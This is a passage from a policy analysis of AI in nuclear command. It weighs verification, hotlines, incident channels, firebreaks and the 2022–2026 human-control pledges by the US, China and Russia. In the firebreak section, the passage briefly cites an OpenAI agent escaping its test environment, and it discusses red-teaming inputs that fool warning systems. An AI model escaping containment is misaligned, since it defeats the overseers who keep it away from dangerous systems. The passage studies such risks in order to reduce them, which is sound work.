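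Optimists can answer that this demands more certainty than nuclear treaties ever provided. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some doubt would have remained with either number. Each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. Opponents of a ban also made much of the possibility that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Somebody will always be able to describe an equally clever way to hide software. Daley would settle for detecting significant violations early enough to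 respond.

Technical work gives this position some support. Baker argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has managed before. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until much more research is done. Experts can begin that research before governments agree on anything. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Daley acknowledges that research on verifying AI would need to produce results much faster.

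Nearly all of this work is about large data centres, so it supports the optimists less than it appears to. Their case for verifying human control has to rest on the simpler idea that a state can design its systems for inspection if it wants others to believe it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes such a proposal by a researcher named Hickey, who draws on the 1987 missile treaty to argue for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. For a launch system, that could mean a physical gap in the firing circuit that two officers have to close by hand, with no data line across it. Inspectors could examine the gap without reading any code, much as they once examined missiles.

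Such a gap would also answer part of the objection about timing, because bridging it would take hours of physical work and involve a number of people who might reveal it. It also has some value as a costly signal, since a government that wanted the option of automatic launch would give up more by installing it than one that didn't. However, a second, secret circuit would still bypass the gap, and a state with a small arsenal may be unwilling to let inspectors near the first circuit.

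A rival could obtain partial evidence that a launch requires human action. Pessimists seem to be right, however, that it could not verify whether the person would think before acting. Drills and interviews offer hints, but they take place outside a crisis and involve people who work for the state under suspicion. A government with submarines that nobody can find might reasonably accept such limited evidence. One that believes AI has exposed its missiles needs an inspection that would catch about nine cheats in ten, and no current method of checking an officer's judgement comes close to that rate.

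## Which measures work without good will

A government that can't check its rival's promises can still choose measures that don't depend on them. The trust threshold helps identify such measures because it falls as the possible loss shrinks. If a state gains 1 from a measure when its rival is benign and loses 4 when the rival is hostile, it should want to be at least 80% sure that the rival is benign before adopting the measure. If the loss is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 9%. If the measure helps the state even when the rival is hostile, the state doesn't need to trust its rival.

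The table lists the main kinds of measure, starting with those that assume the least good will.

| Measure | Good will it assumes | What a hostile partner could do | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing one's own launch procedures | None, if one's forces would survive an attack | Attack during the delay | Small for hidden forces, severe for exposed ones |
| Hotlines and incident notices | A shared wish to avoid accidental war | Lie, stall or not answer | Some time, or a false explanation believed |
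| Rules about visible conduct | Willingness to keep a rule that others can see | Break it openly or use civilian proxies | Usually one encounter |
| Pledges about hidden practice | Honesty | Sign and do the opposite | Little, unless others relied on the pledge |
| Joint testing and shared data | Honesty, and restraint in using what one learns | Learn how to fool the system | Possibly the reliability of one's warning system |

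### Steps a state can take alone

Nuclear risk reduction should "deliberately reintroduce time into nuclear decision-making", according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). A state can do this by giving up launch on warning and planning to retaliate only after an attack has landed. It can also de-alert its missiles, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere, so that preparing a launch takes hours or days. Both measures protect the state from acting on its own false alarms, whatever its rival wants.

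A hostile rival could attack during the delay. If half of a state's warheads are on submarines that nobody can find, waiting puts only the other half at risk, and the rival still faces retaliation. A state that keeps all its missiles in known silos could lose nearly all of them, so slowing down would require it to trust its rival. In a crisis, returning warheads to their missiles after de-alerting may also look like preparation for an attack. Giving up launch on warning avoids this problem because it changes only a plan, but the rival can't see the change. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants nuclear-armed states to agree to move away from prompt retaliation. A state with safe submarines has good reason to move away from it without waiting for the others.

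Independent checks on warnings have a smaller drawback. In the earlier example of a warning system that gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, only about 1% of alarms were real. Suppose the state adds a second sensor with the same error rates and acts only when both report an attack on the same day. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on one day in 100 million, and about 99% of joint alarms will be real. However, the pair will miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

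AI could remove most of this benefit without anyone noticing. A single flaw can set off both alarms if one model interprets the data from both sensors, or if developers train two models on the same simulated attacks. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also appeared on the second, the share of joint alarms that were real would fall from 99% to 9%. A different kind of sensor, read by someone who hasn't seen the AI's conclusion, is probably a better check than another model.

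A technical firebreak is a barrier that keeps an AI tool away from data or equipment outside its assigned job. Kimball would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and AI-assisted software out of nuclear target selection. The European Leadership Network wants several layers of firebreaks. It cites the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 as a reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism like the one that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A state that installs these barriers loses only the speed of a direct connection, so a hostile rival gains very little.

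Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also proposes independent audits and technical talks between nuclear-armed states on firebreaks. Those would require more good will than the barrier itself, because auditors would have to see how it works.

Even if a firebreak stops software from launching a missile, the software's conclusions can still reach a leader through a briefing. The European Leadership Network therefore adds minimum conditions. Decision-makers must know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions behind them, and have enough time and authority to disregard them.

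AI may also enter nuclear decisions in ways that nobody planned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) includes an imagined future, written for a workshop of officials and experts, in which states keep AI out of nuclear decisions but some analysts fear that it has entered through cyber defence and the filtering of intelligence. A state might find such uses through a fail-safe review, in which it searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could go wrong. The United States conducted one in 2022. The European Leadership Network wants states to repeat these reviews as the technology changes, and to test whether someone could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

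Another imagined future illustrates an objection to acting alone. The United States and China limit AI in their nuclear command systems, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt it quickly and take advantage of that restraint. The cautious powers must then choose between staying vulnerable and joining the race.

The scenario is invented, and the objection is stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. A state that refused to use AI to track mobile missiles might well give its rival an advantage. It is harder to see what North Korea would gain from an American firebreak while American submarines could still retaliate. The bigger weakness of acting alone is that an American firebreak does nothing to prevent a false alarm in Pyongyang.

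### Hotlines and incident notices

Governments have to communicate to deal with mistakes on the other side. A hotline requires only the weak version of benign intentions, that both sides want to avoid an accidental war. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the first one, a telegraph cable and a radio link, in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Both governments used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to UNIDIR's 2024 report *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. So the hotline worked even when the superpowers were backing opposite sides in a war, though nobody can say what would have happened without it.

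A hostile partner could use a hotline to lie, or to stall the caller while it prepared an attack. The caller can check some claims against its own sensors. Stalling matters little to a state that doesn't need to launch quickly, so hotlines are safer for governments that have already given themselves more time.

The partner can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The OpenAI-Berkeley proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report two explanations from researchers. One is that the Chinese military regards transparency as a disadvantage and thinks such measures make brazen behaviour seem normal. The other is that Chinese officials avoid taking the blame for a mistake or bringing bad news to their leaders.

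Better equipment won't help if the first explanation is right, because the refusal was deliberate, but procedures might help if the second is. For example, the two militaries could agree that a duty officer answers every call, so that nobody has to decide whether to pick up. Neither explanation implies that China wanted a war, and a dispute about a balloon is much less serious than a missile alert. China might answer in a nuclear crisis, but it would be unwise to count on it. The European Leadership Network recommends testing hotlines regularly, which could at least show in advance whether anyone will answer.

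AI makes it harder to know who is calling on a hotline. The OpenAI-Berkeley proceedings warn that software may soon be able to hold a convincing conversation in someone else's voice, and that with three major military powers, one might try to exploit a crisis call between the other two. Fakes made with AI spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and Su and colleagues think a hotline dedicated to AI-related operations could be particularly useful to those two countries.

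A government can start reducing this danger on its own by attaching cryptographic records of origin to its messages. Watermarks, which are signals hidden in AI-generated content, offer weaker protection because a forger can strip them from a fake or add them to a genuine recording.

A state sends an incident notice to tell its rival that a system has malfunctioned. The European Leadership Network wants crisis procedures to cover AI incidents, but participants in the OpenAI-Berkeley workshop did not settle some basic questions, including what would count as an incident and why anyone would report one accurately.

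*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial answer to the earlier worry that a hostile state could blame an attack on its software. A state's claim of a malfunction is more believable if it has already disclosed the weakness that caused the accident. But a hostile state could disclose a weakness in advance to prepare an excuse, and an honest disclosure might show attackers which weakness to exploit. Advance disclosure therefore works best for faults that a state can describe without revealing how to trigger them.

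### Rules about conduct that others can see

Rules of conduct require slightly more good will, because each side must keep following them when breaking them would be convenient. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea agreement. The United States proposed talks on naval incidents in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, and FAS describe its main rules:

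- Ships stay well clear of each other and don't hinder the other side's formations.
- Surveillance ships keep a safe distance from the ships they are watching.
- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review them.

In a protocol signed in 1973, each side also promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

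A captain who breaks these rules does so in view of the other crew, so secret cheating is almost impossible. The harm is usually limited to that encounter, though a collision could still kill people.

There is good evidence that the agreement lasted. By 1980 relations had deteriorated, and officials in Washington were considering how to respond to an incident involving the landing ship USS *Harlan County*. A Pentagon lawyer warned that one proposed response might let the Soviets claim a breach, and argued that the annual review was the proper place to seek redress. Two weeks later an American delegation raised the incident in Moscow, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The Americans skipped the social events to show their displeasure. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements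 between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow.

There is less evidence that the agreement prevented accidents. On 12 April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low passes close to the American destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic (U.S. Naval Institute, *Revisit Incidents at Sea*). The Russian navy still hosted a review meeting in Moscow on 8 June, according to EU Reporter (2017). The meetings gave the two sides somewhere to complain, but they didn't stop a government that wanted to intimidate. According to SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023), it is unclear how well the existing mechanisms will deal with incidents at sea, and close tracking of ships will probably become more common.

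The United States and China have had a maritime consultation agreement since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Incidents have continued, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Some critics doubt that the 1972 U.S.-Soviet model suits China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* presents the objection that an agreement between navies would not cover Chinese law enforcement vessels, small cargo ships and fishing trawlers. It also presents the argument that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas Washington and Beijing interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. If that is right, the 1972 agreement rested on a more specific shared interest than avoiding war. But the model has some Chinese support. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese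 military, cited it when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI.

The 1988 agreement on missile launches requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to say where it will be launched and where it will land. The notices go through permanent risk reduction centres in the two capitals. A hostile state could announce a test to disguise an attack, but one missile heading for a declared area looks nothing like a strike large enough to disarm a nuclear power. If one side stops sending notices, the other must again rely on its sensors.

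Shoker and colleagues report that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches after it invaded Ukraine, when fears of nuclear escalation were high. That shows the exchange lasted, but doesn't show that it reduced false alarms. A launch notice also has to reach the crew watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway announced a research rocket in advance, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crew, and their alert went all the way to President Boris Yeltsin. If the warning system uses AI, crews could also use notices to check the software against a real missile whose route they already knew.

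CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would apply the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to military drones and other autonomous systems. Other states can observe how a drone behaves even if they can't inspect its software. The most useful rules would be ones that no state gains by breaking. For example, each state could announce that its drones will fire only if fired upon, which would prevent drones from starting a fight if every state made this commitment and kept it.

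CNAS also suggests visible markings to show how autonomous a craft is, and areas that autonomous craft may not enter. But a state can paint a misleading mark on a drone, and the places that most need an exclusion zone are often those whose ownership is disputed.

Even a sensible rule will fail if it endangers those who obey it. Before the First World War, the law of naval warfare restricted how ships could attack merchant vessels. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule requiring drones to broadcast their positions in wartime would probably fail for the same reason.

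Su and colleagues propose extending such rules to underwater encounters, building on a voluntary naval code that China, France, Russia and the United States joined in 2014. They cite a December 2023 test in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI to analyse sonar data as a way of tracking Chinese submarines. Rules of conduct could cover how close an underwater drone comes to a submarine. They would be much less useful against the AI analysis, because the submarine's crew can't observe it.

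### Pledges about hidden practice

A promise that people will decide on nuclear use concerns procedures that outsiders can't see. Kahn's *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (2022) argues that a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers would put in writing what they already do and require no concessions. CNAS likewise expects cheating to do little harm, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice. Both are probably right that little would be lost, but a pledge that mostly restates existing practice also gives a rival very little new information.

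A government that relies on such a pledge has more to lose if others break it. CNAS warns that a state that cut its military AI programmes because it believed others were following a code of conduct would be vulnerable if they cheated. Democracies may be especially at risk because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign.

A human control pledge could also make some states more dangerous. CNAS points out that a government afraid of an attack on its leaders might feel safer with an automatic system for retaliation. Without one, its leaders might launch on an ambiguous warning because they fear being killed before they can order retaliation. The argument has some force for a small nuclear power with a single vulnerable headquarters, but an automatic system can fire by mistake. Giving officers in the field authority to retaliate, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimetr,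 meets part of the same need while keeping people involved.

Kahn also wrote in 2022 that no country had put machine learning into its nuclear early warning, command or weapons platforms, so a pledge would not require anyone to give up an existing capability. AI-based cyber defence is now entering American nuclear command, so a broad pledge to keep AI out would mean giving up more than it would have then, though a narrow pledge about the launch decision would still mean giving up little.

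Some pledges concern equipment as well as procedures, and a rival is more likely to notice a new kind of submarine than a new launch procedure. Kahn and CNAS want states to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed aircraft and submarines, and Kahn notes that the US Air Force plans to arm its B-21 bomber with nuclear weapons only when a crew is flying it. But the B-21 may also fly without a crew, and the same craft can often carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Su and colleagues therefore say that a ban might have to cover every craft able to carry both, since a state could otherwise call a nuclear drone conventional.

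### Testing together and sharing results

In joint testing, each side learns something about the other's technology. The most limited form is for a military to publish how it tests its AI without describing any particular system. States could also agree on common testing standards or pay for shared civilian research on AI safety, which CNAS compares to the joint American-Soviet space mission of 1975.

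But help with testing may give a rival better weapons. CNAS leaves open whether an adversary with reliable AI is more dangerous than one whose AI is prone to accidents. The answer seems to depend on what the AI does. A more reliable Russian warning system makes Americans safer because it lowers the risk that Russia will launch at them by mistake. They are less safe if Russia has more reliable software for finding American submarines. Cooperation should therefore start with methods for preventing false alarms that don't also improve targeting.

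The OpenAI-Berkeley proceedings propose joint red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Shoker and colleagues argue that the results can show what a model does while revealing little about how its developers built it. They also hope that sharing the results would help governments agree on which risks are real, because states join confidence-building measures only if they see the danger the same way.

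This protects a company's trade secrets better than it protects a warning system, because an enemy could use a list of inputs that fool the system to fake an attack or hide one. Rivals could jointly test commercial models or models built for the exercise, but showing each other the systems they actually use would be reckless. A hostile participant could also hide its own system's faults while learning about everyone else's. Even honest testers see only part of what a large model can do.

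Most precedents involve friendly states. NATO's cyber defence centre runs an annual exercise called Locked Shields, which drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. The OpenAI-Berkeley proceedings acknowledge that states with little trust in each other can find it difficult to organise even simulations.

### Where the published proposals fall

The published lists of AI confidence-building measures include proposals from almost every part of this scale. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report from the Institute for Security and Technology, rates its proposals by how much effort and international collaboration they involve.

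| List | Proposal needing least good will | Proposal needing most |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Announcing how one's own drones will respond to attack | Shared research on AI safety |
| Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | A national response team for AI crises | Sharing testing methods with adversaries |
| *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (OpenAI-Berkeley), 2023 | Hotlines | Joint red teaming |
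| UNIDIR, 2024 | National AI strategies | Shared lessons from testing |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | Fail-safe reviews | Common methods of assessing AI risks |
| European Leadership Network, 2026 | Longer decision time | Exchanging national principles on human control |

The European Leadership Network's proposals need the least good will overall, but six lists are too few to establish a trend.

The effort a measure takes is a poor guide to how much trust it needs. Wehsener and colleagues put an ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon at the low end of one scale, and the American president using a shared hotline to speak to the Russian and Chinese leaders at the high end. The hotline call takes far more effort than the message but needs about the same good will. An official statement that a human will stay in the loop takes almost no effort,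 yet its value depends entirely on the honesty of the state making it.

At a workshop in May 2024, delegates from a group of governments scored each of UNIDIR's proposals from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for likely impact.

| Proposal | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
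| Agree on high-risk uses and principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The most acceptable proposal was one that a state can carry out alone, and the one with the highest expected impact would commit states to common principles. Talks between militaries scored well on both measures. The differences are small, and the scores reflect delegates' expectations rather than results. UNIDIR also did not limit the group to nuclear-armed states, whose views matter most here.

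### Whether these measures reassure anyone

A hostile state can accept most of these measures as easily as a benign one, so hotlines and launch notices are largely useless to a government that fears a deliberate attack. For example, a neighbour worried about invasion learns almost nothing from Russia's missile notices.

Nuclear war could also start by accident. Suppose the chance of war is 0.2% a year by accident and another 0.2% by choice. Over 25 years, the total chance is about 9.5%. Measures that halved the chance of an accident would lower the total to about 7.2%. These figures are invented, but such measures would reduce the risk whatever each side thought of the other.

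Preventing accidents can also help with trust indirectly, because fewer benign states would have an incident to explain.

Keeping up a measure when relations are bad also provides some reassurance. A government loses nothing by sending launch notices in a quiet year, but during a war it might prefer to keep its enemies uncertain. Russia's decision to keep sending them is therefore modest evidence that it didn't want Americans to mistake a test for an attack, though it is no evidence about Russian aims in Ukraine.

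A government that benefits from its rival's fear is harder to deal with. It may want to avoid an accident and still leave the hotline unanswered for an hour, because the silence puts pressure on the other side. The rival can't fix this with a better hotline, but it can make sure that its own officers don't need an answer within the hour, provided that enough of its missiles would survive an attack during that time.

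## The pledges of 2022 to 2026, tested against the conditions

Since 2022 nuclear-armed governments have made several statements about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons and, more recently, about warning each other when AI misbehaves. To reassure a worried rival without other evidence, a pledge of this kind would have to meet six conditions:

1. The parties have compatible aims on the matter at hand.
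2. A hostile state would not make the same pledge.
3. Each government controls its own AI well enough to keep its word.
4. The other side can observe whether it does.
5. The pledge would survive a crisis, a new government or a shift in power.
6. Every state that matters has joined.

A pledge can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. For instance, an incident channel can help even if a hostile state would also join it.

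### The American, British and French promise of 2022

In 2021 an American commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt recommended restricting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed publicly committing to this. He recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would hand such decisions to AI. The commitment got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, perhaps because the department had bigger worries.

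In 2022 the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and the three governments set out their position in a joint working paper.

McGuire's account is good evidence that the promise was sincere and that the Pentagon gave up nothing it wanted by making it. A hostile government with no plans for automatic launch could therefore have made the same promise.

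"Informing" is the most demanding word in the American sentence. Read strictly, it requires people to take part in both producing the warnings and assessments that reach the president and giving the order. That would rule out letting software alone turn sensor data into a recommendation. But McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the policy as keeping AI out of nuclear command, and expects AI to be very useful in early warning. The strict reading and McGuire's view are compatible only if people really check what the AI produces, and a rival can't verify that they do.

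The promise is also less clear about what happens after a nuclear war begins. McGuire thinks AI would probably be making many decisions by then, potentially including some about using nuclear weapons, and he insists on human control only over the initial decision to use them. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, describes a president approving a general plan to destroy China's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons already in the region then carrying out the strikes. Vaddi was speaking for himself about a possible future, and the United States has no nuclear weapons of this kind. Still, a Chinese planner could reasonably ask whether such an attack would count as under human control.

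The pledge has lasted reasonably well. In March 2025, under a new president, General Cotton repeated to the Senate the promise to keep a human in the loop. However, the three governments that made the pledge are allies and don't fear a nuclear attack from one another. The states they needed to reassure, Russia and China, made no matching promise.

### One sentence from Beijing

The United States spent about two years trying to get a similar statement from China. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024) suggests that China hesitated because the United States had already made its commitment publicly, so China could look as if it had been coaxed into copying it.

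In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a "blueprint for action". According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted it, including its pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China didn't sign, and the hosts had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made China's decision sound ominous.

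Two months later, in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported this White House wording for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Vaddi says the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. He counts that as a win in dealing with China, though he wouldn't call it an agreement.

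The Lima sentence covers much less than the American promise or the Seoul blueprint because it concerns "the decision" and not the actions that inform it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, draws the same distinction between the decision to use nuclear weapons and the use of AI in the wider command system. China may have preferred the narrower wording because it wanted to keep AI in its warning systems. The outcome is also consistent with China disliking the forum in Seoul or wanting to make the concession to Biden directly.

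If an American official had put the chance that China was benign at 0.4, and thought that 95% of benign governments and 90% of hostile ones would accept the Lima sentence, China's acceptance would raise that chance only to 0.41. Beijing's long reluctance suggests that agreeing had some drawback for it. But a benign China would find it about as embarrassing to seem to follow Washington as a hostile one would, so that drawback doesn't help the official tell them apart.

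With the same invented percentages, a refusal would have lowered the chance to 0.25. Real refusals are harder to interpret, because states reject texts for many reasons. China rejected the Seoul blueprint but accepted the Lima sentence within ten weeks. In February 2026, thirty-five countries signed a military AI declaration at a summit in Spain. The United States and China did not, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). Few people would conclude from the US decision that the United States had given up on human control.

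The Lima sentence at least gave each government words it could quote to the other, but for a while neither did much with them. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. The following May, CNAS (2026) reported that the two leaders had not discussed AI in depth and that no further talks had taken place. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm the commitment and to have experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations.

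### The General Assembly and the Rome Declaration

The United Nations General Assembly also voted on AI in nuclear command in 2025. Its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so a government can support one without changing anything. A government may also oppose a resolution because it dislikes a single paragraph. A vote is therefore a poor guide to how a state runs its nuclear forces.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026, issued by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts, commits no nuclear-armed state to anything. Kimball describes it as an appeal to governments to avoid the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, with help from the companies that develop the most advanced models. A panel on nuclear weapons at the laureates' assembly near Rome that month included a speaker from OpenAI. Developers could help governments control their own AI, since developers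 know better than most diplomats how often their models fail to follow instructions.

### The incident channel of September 2026

The next official step dealt with AI accidents. American and Chinese experts had kept discussing this subject while relations between their governments worsened. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes several years of quiet meetings on topics such as loss of control over AI, cyber threats and the meaning of technical terms.

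One such dialogue, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, led to the papers by Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang. Both came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to AsiaOne, Sisson proposed that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted to bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare, setting up a military hotline for AI incidents, and agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries couldn't use the term to justify different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

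A red line against autonomous cyberattacks would reduce accidental intrusions, but it would also give a victim much more reason to think that each remaining intrusion was deliberate. In the earlier example with 900 benign rivals and 100 hostile ones, AI agents from 90 of the benign rivals intruded by accident, and the chance that an intruder was hostile was 0.36. If a red line cut the 90 accidents to 9, that chance would rise to 0.85. Sisson's rule would also still let a person order such an attack. The rule is probably worth having anyway, but it would make a reliable way to explain the remaining accidents more important.

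The governments agreed on something like Jiang's hotline. Before the summit, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents.

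*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes from the two official accounts, which differ. In the American one, the countries agreed to *establish* a dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and to form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese one, they "can continue their dialogue on AI" and prevent its misuse together, and "AI must be kept under human control". Each government seems to have emphasised what it cared about more. The absence of a channel from the quoted Chinese passage matters more than the absence of human control from the American one, because a channel needs somebody to answer at both ends.

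Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. How quickly the other side answers may matter even more. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that Chinese officials avoid talking to their American counterparts until China's top leaders decide on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

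Slow approval could make the channel work against honest governments. In the earlier example, 50 intruders were hostile and 90 were benign. Suppose 40% of the hostile ones promptly send a notice that falsely blames their software. The table shows what the victim should conclude, depending on whether honest governments explain quickly or slowly.

| Honest governments that explain promptly | Chance the intruder is hostile after a prompt notice | After silence |
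|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.27 |

A prompt explanation is reassuring if honest governments can give one quickly. But if they need days to get approval, most prompt explanations come from hostile states that prepared them in advance, and a quick response becomes a bad sign. The figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever hostile states are more likely than honest ones to explain in time.

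Jiang's version of the hotline offers a partial remedy. A government could use it to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or *still under investigation*. If both leaderships had authorised it beforehand, a duty officer could send the third message within minutes, before anyone knew what had happened. A hostile state could send the same message, but an honest government would no longer have to leave the victim without a reply while it investigated.

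It also matters which officials the channel connects. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. Washington divides the subject between several agencies, and the treasury secretary took the lead on the channel. A notice about an intrusion into nuclear command would have to reach the officers watching for an attack. Norway warned Russia about its 1995 rocket launch, but the warning did not reach those officers.

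The precedents for regular talks are fairly encouraging. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the maritime consultation agreement as their model and argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue on shared risks going when its scope is narrow, the meetings are regular and both sides find it useful. Both governments described their AI dialogue as covering "risks and benefits", which is too broad by that standard. A discussion of benefits could easily turn into an argument about American chip restrictions, since China maintains that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

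### The Shenzhen summit

On 11 November 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were discussing AI in nuclear command ahead of a meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen. Citing that report, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) said negotiators had largely dropped the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula from the talks and were concentrating on areas of possible consensus. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed in *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) that working groups had discussed AI in key weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

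These articles all repeat one newspaper's unnamed sources, so they don't confirm each other. The newspaper had made a similar forecast in November 2023, when it reported that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) recounts that experts doubted either country would accept a binding limit, and that the summit led to talks on AI risk instead. The Lima sentence, which followed a year later, was much narrower than the forecast ban.

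The declaration that the three leaders issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full, has four points, none of which mentions AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration therefore included the reported joint statement against nuclear war but not the reported agreement on AI. The negotiators may have failed to agree on AI, left it for later, or never been as close as the sources suggested.

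The promise never to fight a nuclear war has a discouraging history. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and its officials have since threatened nuclear use. Making the promise evidently doesn't stop a state from exploiting others' fear of nuclear war.

Moscow also gave the promised dialogue little support. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable, and that Putin later acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for talking about starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three powers (Kommersant's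 *Рябков* (2026)). He did say that the leaders' talks might bring a detailed examination of the subject closer.

Ryabkov's remark doesn't strictly contradict the declaration, because an informal exchange on nuclear risks could take place without formal arms control talks. But what Putin and Ryabkov said within a day of Russia's promise of dialogue gives other governments very little evidence that Russia would keep it.

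### Russia's position

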